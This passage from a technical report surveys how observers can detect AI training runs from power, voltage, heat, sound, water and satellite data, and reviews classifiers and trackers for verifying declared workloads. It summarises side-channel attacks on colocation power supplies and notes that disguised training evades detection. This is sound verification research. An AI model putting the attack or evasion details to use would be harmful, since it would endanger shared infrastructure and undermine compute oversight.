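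The voltage at a USB or HDMI port could carry a cruder version of the signal. Both connectors have a 5-volt pin that shares a power supply and ground wiring with other parts of the computer. When those parts draw more current, the voltage across any shared resistance changes. An extra 20 amperes through half a milliohm shifts it by 10 millivolts. Voltage regulators remove part of this shift and other components add noise, so signal quality depends on the machine. The attacker only has to plug in a device, which could look like an ordinary peripheral. HDMI matters mainly for workstations, since data-centre cards such as the H200 have no display outputs.

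A receiver can pick up electromagnetic fields without contact, but the fields weaken quickly with distance. The two conductors of a supply cable carry equal currents in opposite directions, so their fields mostly cancel, and the remainder falls roughly with the square of the distance. A receiver 1 metre away gets about a ten-thousandth of the field at 1 centimetre. Attacks from further away therefore rely on high-frequency emissions, which radiate better and change with the workload. Gargiulo and Kulp cite several electromagnetic attacks, which mostly try to recover a model's architecture or weights.

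### Rack and facility meters

Kimpson and colleagues expect an inspector's meter to measure the power feed of a rack or a whole facility about ten times a second. An inspector could clamp the meter onto an existing input cable and seal it against tampering. Its sampling rate would be a million times lower than that of the probe on the H200, but still high enough for the usual range of training step rates.

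The cadence of training steps can be clearer farther from the chip. When Kimpson and colleagues trained on a single A100, its power draw varied by only a few watts around 370 watts in each step. A single card exchanges no gradients with other cards, so its power trace lacks the deep communication dips that a facility meter can record from a large job.

The equipment between the chips and the meter may weaken the signal, much as averaging does. Power supplies contain capacitors that smooth rapid changes, and a site may also have batteries that smooth slower ones. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their main simulations that the signal passes through unchanged, but they also try low-pass filters, which weaken everything above a cutoff frequency. The mildest filter, with an 8-hertz cutoff, leaves a 0.9-hertz swing almost intact, while the strongest, with a 0.5-hertz cutoff, lets about 30 percent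 of it through. Enough energy storage between the chips and the meter could flatten the swing completely.

There is little data on how much real equipment weakens the signal. The Dominion record described by Mishra and colleagues shows that power swings at 0.2 to 0.7 hertz can travel from a data centre to the transmission network. It doesn't show how large the swings were at the chips, so nobody can use it to calculate the loss. Kimpson and colleagues say that claims about what reaches an external meter will remain predictions until somebody measures the signal on the device and at the meter at the same time.

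### A neighbouring tenant's socket

In a colocation data centre, several companies keep their own servers in one building and share its power distribution. A tenant can measure the current into its own servers but not into anyone else's. Islam and Ren (2018) showed in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* that a tenant can still track the others' power use by measuring the voltage at its own socket. They were concerned about sabotage, because an attacker who knows when the other tenants draw the most power can add its own load at that moment and overload the shared supply.

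The method relies on Ohm's law. All the servers' current flows through the same line from the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), so the voltage at every socket is approximately

V = V_UPS − R · ΣIₙ

where R is the resistance of the shared line and Iₙ is the current of server n. In principle, a drop in V reveals a rise in total current. In practice, the drop changes by only a few millivolts, while the output of the UPS that Islam and Ren used wandered by as much as 5 volts. An attacker who simply watches the voltage mostly learns about the UPS and the grid.

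Islam and Ren found a much cleaner signal at high frequencies. Most server power supplies contain a power factor correction circuit, which makes the current follow the shape of the mains voltage. It does this by switching on and off 40,000 to 100,000 times a second, and each switch leaves a small ripple in the current. When the attacker filters out everything except a narrow band around the switching frequency, the UPS voltage practically disappears from the equation:

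Ṽ ≈ −R · ΣĨₙ

The tildes mark the filtered signals. The ripple grows with the server's power draw. Different power supply models switch at different frequencies, so the attacker can tell groups of servers apart.

To test this, Islam and Ren connected 13 Dell servers to one power distribution unit in a university server room and divided them among four tenants, one of them the attacker. The servers' power followed patterns taken partly from Facebook and Baidu workloads. An oscilloscope recorded the shared voltage 200,000 times a second for 12 hours, and they calculated a spectrum for every second. The three victims' power supplies produced ripples near 63, 66 and 70 kilohertz, and the correlations between ripple strength and actual power were 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90, respectively. The attacker can therefore tell when each tenant's load rises and falls, but not how many watts it draws.

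This was accurate enough to time an overload. Islam and Ren rearranged the 12 hours of data into a simulated year in which an overload was possible 7.5 percent of the time. An attacker who attacked no more than 10 percent of the time caught 64 percent of these opportunities, and half of the attacks succeeded. Large data centres distribute power in three phases. Islam and Ren could only simulate this setup, which they did by copying their recordings 50 times with random variations. In that simulation, the timing was somewhat less accurate, and the attacker needed servers on all three pairs of phases.

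None of these servers trained an AI model, so the experiment does not show whether a neighbour could detect a training run. One-second spectra follow slow changes in load but would blur a cadence near 1 hertz, much as a one-second average does. Shorter stretches of the same recording could in principle reveal it, but with more noise. AI servers may also produce weaker or less distinct ripples. Islam and Ren note that power supplies of about a kilowatt or more may use two correction circuits that alternate, which makes the ripple smaller and spreads it over more frequencies. They expect the method to work anyway, but they did not test such supplies.

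Measuring voltage on a power line has advantages over measuring heat or fan noise through the air. Islam and Ren point out that heat and noise take a minute or longer to respond to a change in load and are hard to detect more than 5 to 10 metres away. The voltage sensor can also be hidden inside the attacker's own power supply, and many modern supplies already contain a suitable one.

### What grid instruments can record

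Utilities measure the power of large sites for billing and to keep the grid stable. NASPI released *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a study written for the US Department of Energy on whether utilities' existing instruments can record oscillations from AI data centres. The study concluded that common grid instruments record slow oscillations well but understate or distort fast ones.

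The slowest instruments typically send the control room one reading every one to five seconds. Even at one reading a second, they can capture fluctuations only up to 0.5 hertz, and many training steps repeat faster than that. Phasor measurement units report the size and phase of the grid's voltage and current waves 30, 60 or 120 times a second. Waveform recorders store the waves themselves, taking thousands to tens of thousands of samples a second.

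A phasor unit can't measure load swings as fast as its reporting rate suggests. When a load swings once a second, the size of the 60-hertz wave rises and falls at that rate, which is equivalent to adding weak waves at 59 and 61 hertz. The unit filters out frequencies far from 60 hertz, but these two are close enough to pass. A 20-hertz swing adds waves at 40 and 80 hertz, and the filter removes most of both. The international standard for these units requires accuracy only for swings up to 2 hertz in one class of device and 5 hertz in the other.

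Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much of a power swing is lost, both in simulations and on a commercial unit. In one simulation, a standard filter with 60 reports a second reduced a 20-hertz swing by about 80 percent. The commercial unit recorded a 5-hertz swing at full size. At 60 reports a second, it lost 9 percent of an 8-hertz swing and either 72 percent or nearly all of a 27-hertz swing, depending on the filter.

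These losses could let a site exceed a utility's limits unnoticed. Chatterjee and colleagues simulated a 20-hertz swing of 4.8 megawatts and compared it with a 3.5-megawatt limit proposed for Long Island, New York. The waveform data showed a violation, but phasor data with 120 reports a second did not. With a 1-hertz swing, the two types of data gave practically the same result.

The measured frequency can also be wrong, as happened in Texas in October 2024. A phasor unit reporting 30 times a second recorded a swing of 25 megawatts at about 7.5 hertz from a data centre that mined cryptocurrency. A waveform recorder at the same place showed that the swing was really 50 megawatts at about 23 hertz. Aliasing explains the false frequency, since a 23-hertz swing sampled 30 times a second appears at 30 − 23, or 7 hertz.

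Most step cadences lie between 0.1 and 1 hertz, well within the range that phasor units measure accurately. A utility could therefore track the cadence of a large training run with equipment it already uses widely, provided the run's power swings can be distinguished from other loads on the line. Measuring faster changes, such as those within a training step, would require waveform recorders.

The main obstacle to recording waveforms continuously is the amount of data. Sampling three voltages and three currents 10,000 times a second, at two bytes per sample, produces about 10 gigabytes a day for one site. Most recorders therefore store data only when a disturbance triggers them. Jenkins describes the study's recommendation as a hybrid of phasor units and waveform recorders. In one version, a computer in the substation analyses the waveforms and sends only a summary of the oscillations to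 the control room.

Proposed rules may lead utilities to keep such records even if they have no interest in AI training. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, American Transmission Company has proposed a 25-megawatt peak-to-trough limit on oscillations faster than 0.1 hertz. The Texas grid operator has proposed barring large loads from repeatedly changing by more than 10 megawatts within five seconds. To enforce either limit, a utility would have to measure the same swings that reveal a run's cadence.

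## What do heat, cooling and sound give away?

Accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a thermometer in the cooling system responds to the same activity as a power meter, but more slowly, because metal, water and air take time to warm up and cool down.

### How heat smooths a power signal

A simple model treats the equipment as a single object with heat capacity C, in joules per degree. The object loses heat to a coolant at temperature T_c through a thermal resistance R, in degrees per watt. Its temperature T then follows

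C · dT/dt = P − (T − T_c)/R

where P is the power it draws. If P jumps to a new level, T approaches its new value gradually, with a time constant τ = RC. It covers 63 percent of the distance after τ seconds and 95 percent after 3τ.

If P swings regularly at frequency f, the temperature swings too, but by less than it would if the power changed very slowly. The share that survives is

|H(f)| = 1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²)

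Engineers call this a first-order low-pass filter. With a time constant of 60 seconds, it gives these values:

| Change in power | Length of one cycle | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps at 0.9 hertz | 1.1 seconds | 0.3% |
| Large dips in the trace from Choukse and colleagues | 22 seconds | 6% |
| Ten-minute cycle | 10 minutes | 85% |
| Hour-long cycle | 1 hour | 99.5% |

Suppose coolant warms by 10 degrees as it passes through a one-megawatt rack. A lasting 30 percent drop in power would reduce this warming by 3 degrees. If the power instead swings by that amount 0.9 times a second, the coolant temperature swings by about 0.009 degrees, which a sensor that resolves a tenth of a degree will not detect. A very precise sensor might detect the swing in a long recording. But heat passes through several stages on its way outdoors, and a second stage with the same time constant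 as the first would shrink the swing to less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

Longer events are much easier to see in the temperature. During a 30-second pause to save a checkpoint, the temperature falls 39 percent of the way to its idle value. During a five-minute failure, it falls more than 99 percent of the way. Cooling data can therefore show when a large job starts and stops, whether it pauses for minutes at a time and roughly how heavy the load is, but not individual training steps.

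The time constant depends on where the sensor is, because a chip has much less mass than a water loop and heats up faster. With a time constant of 1 second, a 0.9-hertz swing would keep 17 percent of its size, so a sensor on the chip might show a cadence that can't be seen in the coolant temperature. The Energon attack relied partly on chip temperatures.

### What pumps and chillers add

Temperature alone does not measure load, because cooling systems adjust themselves to keep temperatures steady. If a rack's power doubles and the pump doubles the flow, the coolant leaves at the same temperature as before. The heat it carries away is

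Q = ṁ · c · (T_out − T_in)

where ṁ is the mass of coolant that flows past each second and c is its specific heat, about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree for water. About 24 kilograms of water a second, warmed by 10 degrees, carry away one megawatt. An observer who has the flow and both temperatures can calculate the load, with some delay, and could use the result to check a power meter. If the water removes 80 megawatts from a hall whose meter shows 50, the meter is probably missing some of the supply.

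The electricity used by chillers is a less direct measure. Chillers work harder on hot days, and a plant with several chillers switches them on and off in stages, which adds jumps in power use unrelated to the computing.

Even a perfect heat measurement could not establish for certain what type of work was running, because Latif and colleagues measured almost the same power draw for training and a GPU stress test.

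Under the low-pass model, large thermal fluctuations come either from slow changes, such as jobs starting and failing, or from places close to the chips. Google's report of thermal fluctuations in its machine-learning infrastructure can therefore be consistent with such heavy smoothing.

### Recirculated air in shared data centres

In a colocation data centre, a tenant can estimate its neighbours' power use from the temperature of the air entering its own servers. *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) describes how. The attacker would use the estimate to time an overload of the shared power supply, as in Islam and Ren's later work on voltage.

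Most of the hot air leaving a server returns to the cooling units, but some drifts a few metres and enters other racks. Operators can prevent most of this drift by enclosing the aisles between racks. An industry survey that Islam and colleagues cite found that nearly 80 percent of data centres left at least a quarter of their racks without such enclosures.

A high temperature does not always mean total power is high. A nearby rack warms the attacker's sensors more than a distant one, and the attacker's own servers warm them too. By attacking whenever the air was warm, the simulated attacker caught only 3.9 percent of the opportunities to cause an overload.

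Islam and colleagues therefore modelled how each server contributes to each reading:

Tₘ(t) = T_supply(t) + Σₙ Σₖ hₘₙ(k) · pₙ(t − k) + noise

Tₘ is the temperature at sensor m, T_supply is the temperature of the cold air and pₙ is the power of server n. The factor hₘₙ(k) gives the warming at sensor m, k time slots after server n uses one unit of power. Each slot lasts 10 seconds. Hot air took up to 100 seconds to reach the sensors, so each reading depends on about ten slots of past power.

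To work backwards from temperature to power, the attacker uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. In each slot, the filter first assumes that the neighbours' power has not changed and predicts the temperatures that should result. It then corrects its estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + G × (measured temperature − predicted temperature)

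The matrix G determines how far each sensor's error shifts the estimate for each group of servers, and it gives less weight to readings from noisy sensors.

The attacker cannot know the exact values of h for the neighbours' 840 servers, but any tenant can estimate them by visiting the hall, noting its layout and running an airflow simulation. The attacker in this study divided the neighbours into three zones and treated all servers in a zone alike, which made its values of h wrong by 20 percent on average and by as much as 75 percent.

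The method still worked fairly well. With six sensors, the attacker's estimate of the neighbours' total power was off by about 3 percent on average, though Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the error was small partly because much of the power never changed. An attacker active no more than 10 percent of the time caught 54 percent of the opportunities, and 53 percent of its attacks succeeded. Enclosing the aisles made the attacks less accurate, but they still did better than attacks at random times. Varying the temperature of the cold air would offer little protection, because the filter can estimate that temperature too.

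All of this took place in a simulated 200-kilowatt hall. The power traces came from Facebook and Baidu servers and from the job logs of two computing clusters, and none represented AI training. When Islam and colleagues added an artificial jump in power, the filter took up to 15 minutes to catch up. The method may also work poorly on AI clusters, because a large training run can fill a whole hall, leaving no neighbouring tenant to measure it, and liquid cooling carries much of the heat away in pipes.

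The experiment did not recover a model's architecture or a run's progress, and cooling data are a poor source for either. Computing a layer takes a fraction of a second, which is far too short to affect the air temperature. A steady run produces the same heat throughout, so an observer could at most tell how long ago it started.

### Sound from the chip

Some of the sound a computer makes changes almost immediately when its power draw changes. Changing currents make coils and capacitors vibrate, which people sometimes hear as a faint whine. In *Music to My Ears*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) tested whether this sound could reveal which neural network a GPU was running.

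They placed a small microphone with a range of 100 hertz to 80 kilohertz in front of a 3D-printed reflector, 10 centimetres from the target. One target was a desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 2060 Super, a consumer graphics card. They removed the computer's side panel and fixed the card's fan speed so that changes in fan noise would not affect the result. The other was a Jetson Nano, a small single-board computer with a built-in GPU.

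Both machines ran well-known image classifiers, and Arefin and Serwadda trained software to recognise each classifier from its sound. They recorded the training and test sounds on different days so that the software could not rely on background noise. The table gives the best accuracy for each task, with the accuracy of random guessing in brackets.

| Task | RTX 2060 Super | Jetson Nano |
|---|---|---|
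| Identify a basic network | 85.5% (10%) | 96.4% (14%) |
| Identify the family of an unfamiliar variant | 42.1% (11%) | 37.0% (14%) |
| Identify a familiar variant | 68.8% (4%) | 85.6% (6%) |

The attack worked much better on networks whose sounds the software had already learned. In the second task, the software had learned only the basic version of each network and often failed to recognise its variants. A company's own unusual design would probably be even harder to recognise, but Arefin and Serwadda did not test one.

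These results are also best cases. The top accuracy for basic networks ranged from 68.5 to 85.5 percent, depending on which pictures the desktop was classifying. Arefin and Serwadda chose some of their classifiers by their performance on the test recordings, which tends to overstate performance on new ones.

The ultrasonic frequencies in the study may also be wrong. The published code runs the microphone's digital converter on a 187.5-kilohertz clock and uses that as the sampling rate, but converters of this kind usually need several clock cycles per sample, so the real rate may have been lower. The software could still have distinguished the networks, since this only required their recordings to differ consistently.

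Accuracy fell with distance. In the most successful desktop test, it dropped from 85.5 percent at 10 centimetres to 63.5 percent at 60 and 49 percent at 120, all with the side panel off. A server in a data centre has a closed case, several GPUs and loud fans, and stands among many similar machines. Arefin and Serwadda also tested only inference. Training might be easier to recognise in one respect, because the whine could change with every step and so reveal the timing of the steps, but their experiment did not test this.

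### Sound from the fans

Fan noise is a slower signal because fans usually speed up only after the temperature rises. A seven-blade fan turning 100 times a second produces a tone at 700 hertz. If it turns 20 percent faster, the tone rises to 840 hertz and, by a common rule of thumb, the fan becomes about 4 decibels louder. A nearby microphone could therefore track the load over several minutes, much as a thermometer does.

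Fans that run at a constant speed reveal that the equipment is on, but not how heavily it is loaded. Racks that rely mainly on liquid cooling need less air, so there is less fan noise to measure.

### Water records in Iowa

Some data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, and a local utility measures how much they take. In September 2023, O'Brien and Fingerhut (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft’s water consumption*, that Microsoft pumped about 11.5 million gallons (44 million litres) into its data centres in the West Des Moines area in July 2022. That was about 6 percent of all the water used in the district. OpenAI trained GPT-4 at that site and says that it finished in August 2022.

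The timing is suggestive, but the weather could explain much of the water use. According to Microsoft, the Iowa site cools with outside air for most of the year and uses water only when the temperature exceeds 29.3 degrees Celsius. July is usually among the hottest months there. The same training run in January might not have shown up in the water records.

The figure also covers more than one computer. Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI* reports that the company opened its first data centre in West Des Moines in 2012 and later added two more campuses. O'Brien and Fingerhut give no separate figure for the GPT-4 supercomputer or for July of any other year, so their report does not show how much water the training used.

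A monthly water total is a poor guide to a site's load, as a rough calculation shows. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so 44 million litres could absorb about 29 gigawatt-hours of heat. Averaged over the month, that is 39 megawatts. If the site used water only during the 300 hottest hours, the average over those hours would be about 97 megawatts, and for 100 hours it would be about 290. Some of the water may have gone down the drain instead of evaporating, and the amount a site needs depends on how hot the incoming air is as well as on its servers.

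The journalists examined the local water records after Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had disclosed the training site's location in May 2023, so the records did not reveal the site either. In hot weather, similar records could help confirm that a known site is operating. They are much less useful for sites with air-cooled chillers, which can release heat without evaporating water.

### Cooling equipment seen from above

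Much of a large data centre's cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The research group Epoch AI uses these images to estimate how much power a site could use. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate

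IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power means the power of the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the value in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

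These estimates give a site's capacity, not the power it is using, but ordinary satellite photographs do show some signs of activity. In Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, an annotated image of a Meta data centre, many cooling fans show coloured smears caused by motion, probably because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. The analysts concluded from the smears and parked cars that two buildings were operating. In Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, only a few fans show smears and construction equipment is still present, and the analysts put the site's capacity at zero.

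The smears show that fans are turning, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists fan speed among the things analysts cannot determine from these photographs. It concludes that optical images are generally better for following construction than operation, and suggests further research on thermal images.

Thermal cameras record heat directly. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a satellite image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The company said the image showed which substations and cooling systems were under load, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu launched another thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, and it was in commercial operation by the end of June (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates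 Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026).

SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that thermal satellite images can show when a new site begins operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. This is plausible because the change from no load to tens of megawatts is large and lasting. Drones can provide similar evidence at closer range, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to date the start of operations.

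Heat does not identify the work that produced it. The data centre in Rockdale mines bitcoin, but its chillers and substations give off heat much as those at an AI site would. The analytics company SynMax described thermal drone images of Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas built for OpenAI, as "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on a specific NVIDIA chip. The images showed warm cooling equipment, which is good evidence that the site was running. Any conclusion about the workload or the chip must rest on other information.

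Satellites also observe a site only when they pass over it. With one image a day, an analyst cannot tell a job that ran continuously from one that stopped for several hours between images. Sunlight and weather also warm or cool roofs and equipment, so two images can differ even when the load has not changed.

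## Can an observer tell that a machine is training a model?

In tests on single GPUs and small servers, software has distinguished training from other work with 97 to 98 percent accuracy, using either the chips' own readings or a current probe on the supply cable. For whole data centres, the evidence so far comes from simulations, which suggest that a modest power meter could detect a large run within minutes. All of these methods rely on a pattern that training usually produces but that other work can sometimes produce too.

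### Program recognition on supercomputers

The idea began with supercomputer operators who wanted to know what their users were running. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to catch people misusing shared machines, for instance to mine cryptocurrency. They put a single sensor on the power supply of a 36-computer rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second while scientific test programs ran. They then trained a classifier, software that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. When only one program ran at a time, the classifier reliably identified six of ten programs. It was less reliable on programs that drew a nearly constant current.

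Several programs usually share a rack, so Copos and Peisert also added recordings together to imitate a busy rack. Accuracy fell, but programs that used a lot of power remained recognisable. The classifier still identified one of them about 93 percent of the time with ten other programs in the background.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to neural networks in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They released recordings of 3,430 training jobs, covering 26 network designs, from a cluster of NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Each recording contained seven readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier identified the correct design 93 percent of the time using one minute of data from the middle of a job. The best result for the first minute was 83 percent, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way. Every job was a training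 job, so the experiment did not test whether training can be distinguished from inference. Neither study tested users who were trying to hide their work.

### Four tests of training detection

Four studies from 2026 tested whether software can distinguish training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report through NVML: power, temperature, two clock speeds, two measures of utilisation, memory in use, and data traffic to and from the rest of the computer. Gargiulo and Kulp used their current probe on a single H200.

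Kimpson and colleagues had no facility to measure, so they simulated one with Ko and Zhu's model of training power and their own model of inference. In a separate study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to an H200. The software learned what the operator's declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flagged everything else.

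| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine on-chip readings | Supply current | Facility power | Supply current |
| Hardware | Nine GPU types, up to eight GPUs at once | One H200 | None (simulation) | One H200 |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20 | 200,000 |
| Sample | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 930 traces of five seconds | For each test, 200 five-minute traces with a large training run and 200 without | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
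| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen | At least 96% of runs detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | All 188 hidden training episodes detected |

The percentages measure different things. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier sorted recordings into training and everything else, while Gargiulo and Kulp's sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work. Training made up about 62 percent of the recordings in the first collection and 55 percent in the second, so a classifier that labeled every recording "training" would have been right that often.

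### What the classifiers respond to

Both studies used random forests. A random forest contains hundreds of decision trees, each of which classifies a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power varies by more than a certain amount. The forest's answer is the most common classification among the trees.

Rahman and Tajdari divided their recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. These include levels, such as average power, and changes over time, such as how quickly memory use grows or how closely the power resembles its value a few seconds earlier. One reading a second is too slow to follow most training steps directly, so the classifier must rely largely on slower patterns and on any traces of the steps' rhythm that remain after aliasing.

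The version of the classifier proposed for practical use works in two stages. The first uses every feature to decide whether a program is AI work, because AI programs tend to occupy a lot of memory and keep the chip busy. The second separates training from inference and ignores absolute levels of power and memory, so that it doesn't just memorise how much power a particular model draws on a particular GPU.

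Changes over time matter because training and inference can load a chip in the same way on average. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic each performed for every byte it moved to or from memory. In 101 of them, this ratio fell within the range they had measured for training.

Total energy alone cannot distinguish training from reading, despite their claim that energy will always help to reveal training. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much as reading it. But an observer does not know how many tokens the chip has processed, and training on one million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as reading three million.

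### The dip during the optimiser update

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe recorded enough detail to show the phases within a training step. The forward and backward passes drew a fairly steady current. The optimiser update, a phase that inference lacks, produced a brief, deep dip, probably because it mostly moves data in and out of memory.

This dip is separate from the drop in power when accelerators exchange gradients. A single H200 exchanges no gradients, but it still has to update the model's weights.

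Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier used 30 features. Most of them describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and none depends on its absolute strength. The phases of training differed most clearly below 200 hertz. They also built a second test that looks for the dip directly. It first calculates the strength of the current signal, e, in slices of half a millisecond, then smooths this over 20 milliseconds and compares the lowest point with the typical level:

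dip depth = 1 − (lowest smoothed value of e) / (median of e)

If e is normally 10 amperes and falls to 4 during the update, the depth is 0.6. The test requires a depth above a threshold of 0.32 to 0.47, depending on the version of the classifier.

A briefly idle GPU also produces a dip, so the test checks the frequencies inside the dip too. During an optimiser update, more than half of the signal's power lies below 10 kilohertz, while an idle H200 produces mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kilohertz. Gargiulo and Kulp set the depth threshold just high enough that the test added no false alarms in their collection of recordings. When they set the threshold using only some of the recordings and ran the test on the rest, it added some false alarms.

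An observer can see the dip only if they are recording when it happens. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every five-second training trace contained at least one complete update. In a large run with ten-second steps, many five-second recordings would contain no complete update, so an observer would have to record for longer.

### How well the results carry over

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing ten runs of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. They tested their classifier on models whose recordings it had never seen, so it could not score well by memorising its examples. Its 97 percent accuracy therefore shows that it learned something common to many models.

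All of those models ran on the same GPU, though, and the inference was unusually uniform. It consisted only of prefill, repeated in a loop with the same batch size as training. This made the test harder in one way, since prefill closely resembles the forward pass in training. But it is unclear how the classifier would handle decode, or a server whose users send requests at irregular times.

Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2 percent comes from a somewhat easier test. They didn't split windows from the same run between the training and test data, but each program ran almost nine times on average, so the classifier had often been trained on other runs of the same program. In a harder test, they removed each ordinary program from the training data in turn, and average accuracy was still 97.6 percent.

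The classifier was also more than 99 percent accurate on a type of GPU it had not seen, after learning from eight others. When it had learned from only one consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50 percent. An inspector would therefore need examples from a range of similar chips. The collection has no runs on more than eight GPUs and no inference servers handling many users at once, though both are common in large data centres.

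Rahman and Tajdari also compared one desktop GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall socket and found that the two rose and fell almost watt for watt during ordinary work. This shows that the sensor is accurate, but an operator could still report false values. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a possible fallback: estimating how busy a GPU is from timing and memory measurements. These measurements show activity but do not by themselves identify training.

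Kimpson independently checked Gargiulo and Kulp's method by rebuilding their classifier from their published traces, using a lower sampling rate and 25 features. The rebuilt classifier reached 91 percent accuracy, somewhat below the original 97. Kimpson then applied it to new recordings from an H200. A version trained only on ordinary work flagged all the undisguised training, none of the decode and 2.4 percent of the prefill. A version whose training data also included disguised training flagged all of the prefill as training. A classifier that is accurate on one set of recordings may therefore mislabel ordinary work in another.

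Disguised training is harder to detect. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, accuracy averaged 92 percent across all unfamiliar disguises but fell to 43 percent on the most difficult ones. Disguise also reduced training throughput by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements. In a small-scale test by Kimpson and colleagues, disguised training needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

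### Following a line that moves

A facility meter cannot record the fine detail that Gargiulo and Kulp used, but it can record the step cadence of a large run. Because the cadence drifts, a test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency can miss the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a line tracker, which follows a signal as its frequency changes, from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers also search for faint, slowly changing tones.

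The tracker first makes a spectrogram, which shows how the power spectrum changes over time. It cuts a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and calculates a spectrum for each. Sixteen seconds is long enough to separate frequencies 0.0625 hertz apart. The tracker then searches the 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, which correspond to training steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds.

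Next, it turns the spectrogram into a contrast map. If S is the signal's power in bin k of frame j, and M is the median over all the bins in that frame, the contrast is

Lₖⱼ = ln(Sₖⱼ / Mⱼ)

A bin with typical power has a contrast of 0, and one with 20 times that power has a contrast of about 3. The tracker compares each frame only with itself, so a gradual change in the facility's total power does not look like a line.

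The last step is to find the best slowly moving path through the map. A path selects one bin, kⱼ, in each frame. Its score is the sum of the contrasts along the way, minus one point for every bin it moves up or down between frames. The tracker reports the highest possible score, averaged over the N frames:

V = (1/N) · max [ Σⱼ Lₖⱼ − Σⱼ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Suppose a training line with a contrast of 3 moves up by one bin. A path that follows it loses 1 point for the move but gains 3 for the contrast, so the best path follows the line. Random noise also produces bright spots, but they are scattered, and jumping six bins to reach one with a contrast of 2 would lose more points than it gains. A steady or slowly drifting line therefore scores higher than noise.

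There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to try individually. The Viterbi algorithm instead moves through the frames in order and keeps only the best path to each bin. It can discard the others because a worse path to the same bin would stay worse under any continuation. This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons and still finds the best path overall.

Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1 percent of simulated traces without a large training run would exceed it. Even those traces included some training, because every simulated facility ran four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, which together accounted for a tenth of its peak power. The tracker was therefore designed to detect whether one large run dominated the facility, rather than whether any training was taking place.

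The tracker detected every large run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96 percent when it drifted by 1.5 hertz. A conventional test for a fixed peak detected 98 percent of runs with no drift but only 23 percent with 0.4 hertz of drift. An idealised test that was given the average spectra of both kinds of trace in advance detected every run, so there was little room to improve on the tracker.

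### From five minutes to a whole day

A 1 percent false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a facility without a large training run would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this by combining the evidence from successive windows. They compare each score with those of 5,000 simulated traces without a large run and calculate p, roughly the share of those traces that scored at least as high. Each window then contributes a factor of

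e = 1 / (2√p)

The monitor multiplies these factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An ordinary window has a factor below 1, so it reduces the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 comparison traces has a factor of about 35, and two in a row give a product of about 1,250. A clear signal can therefore trigger an alarm within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the monitor raised three false alarms.

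This low rate depends on how closely the simulation resembles a real facility. If inference is more regular than Kimpson and colleagues assumed, false alarms will be more common, and they may recur day after day. They recommend setting the threshold using recordings made at the facility itself when it is known that no training is taking place.

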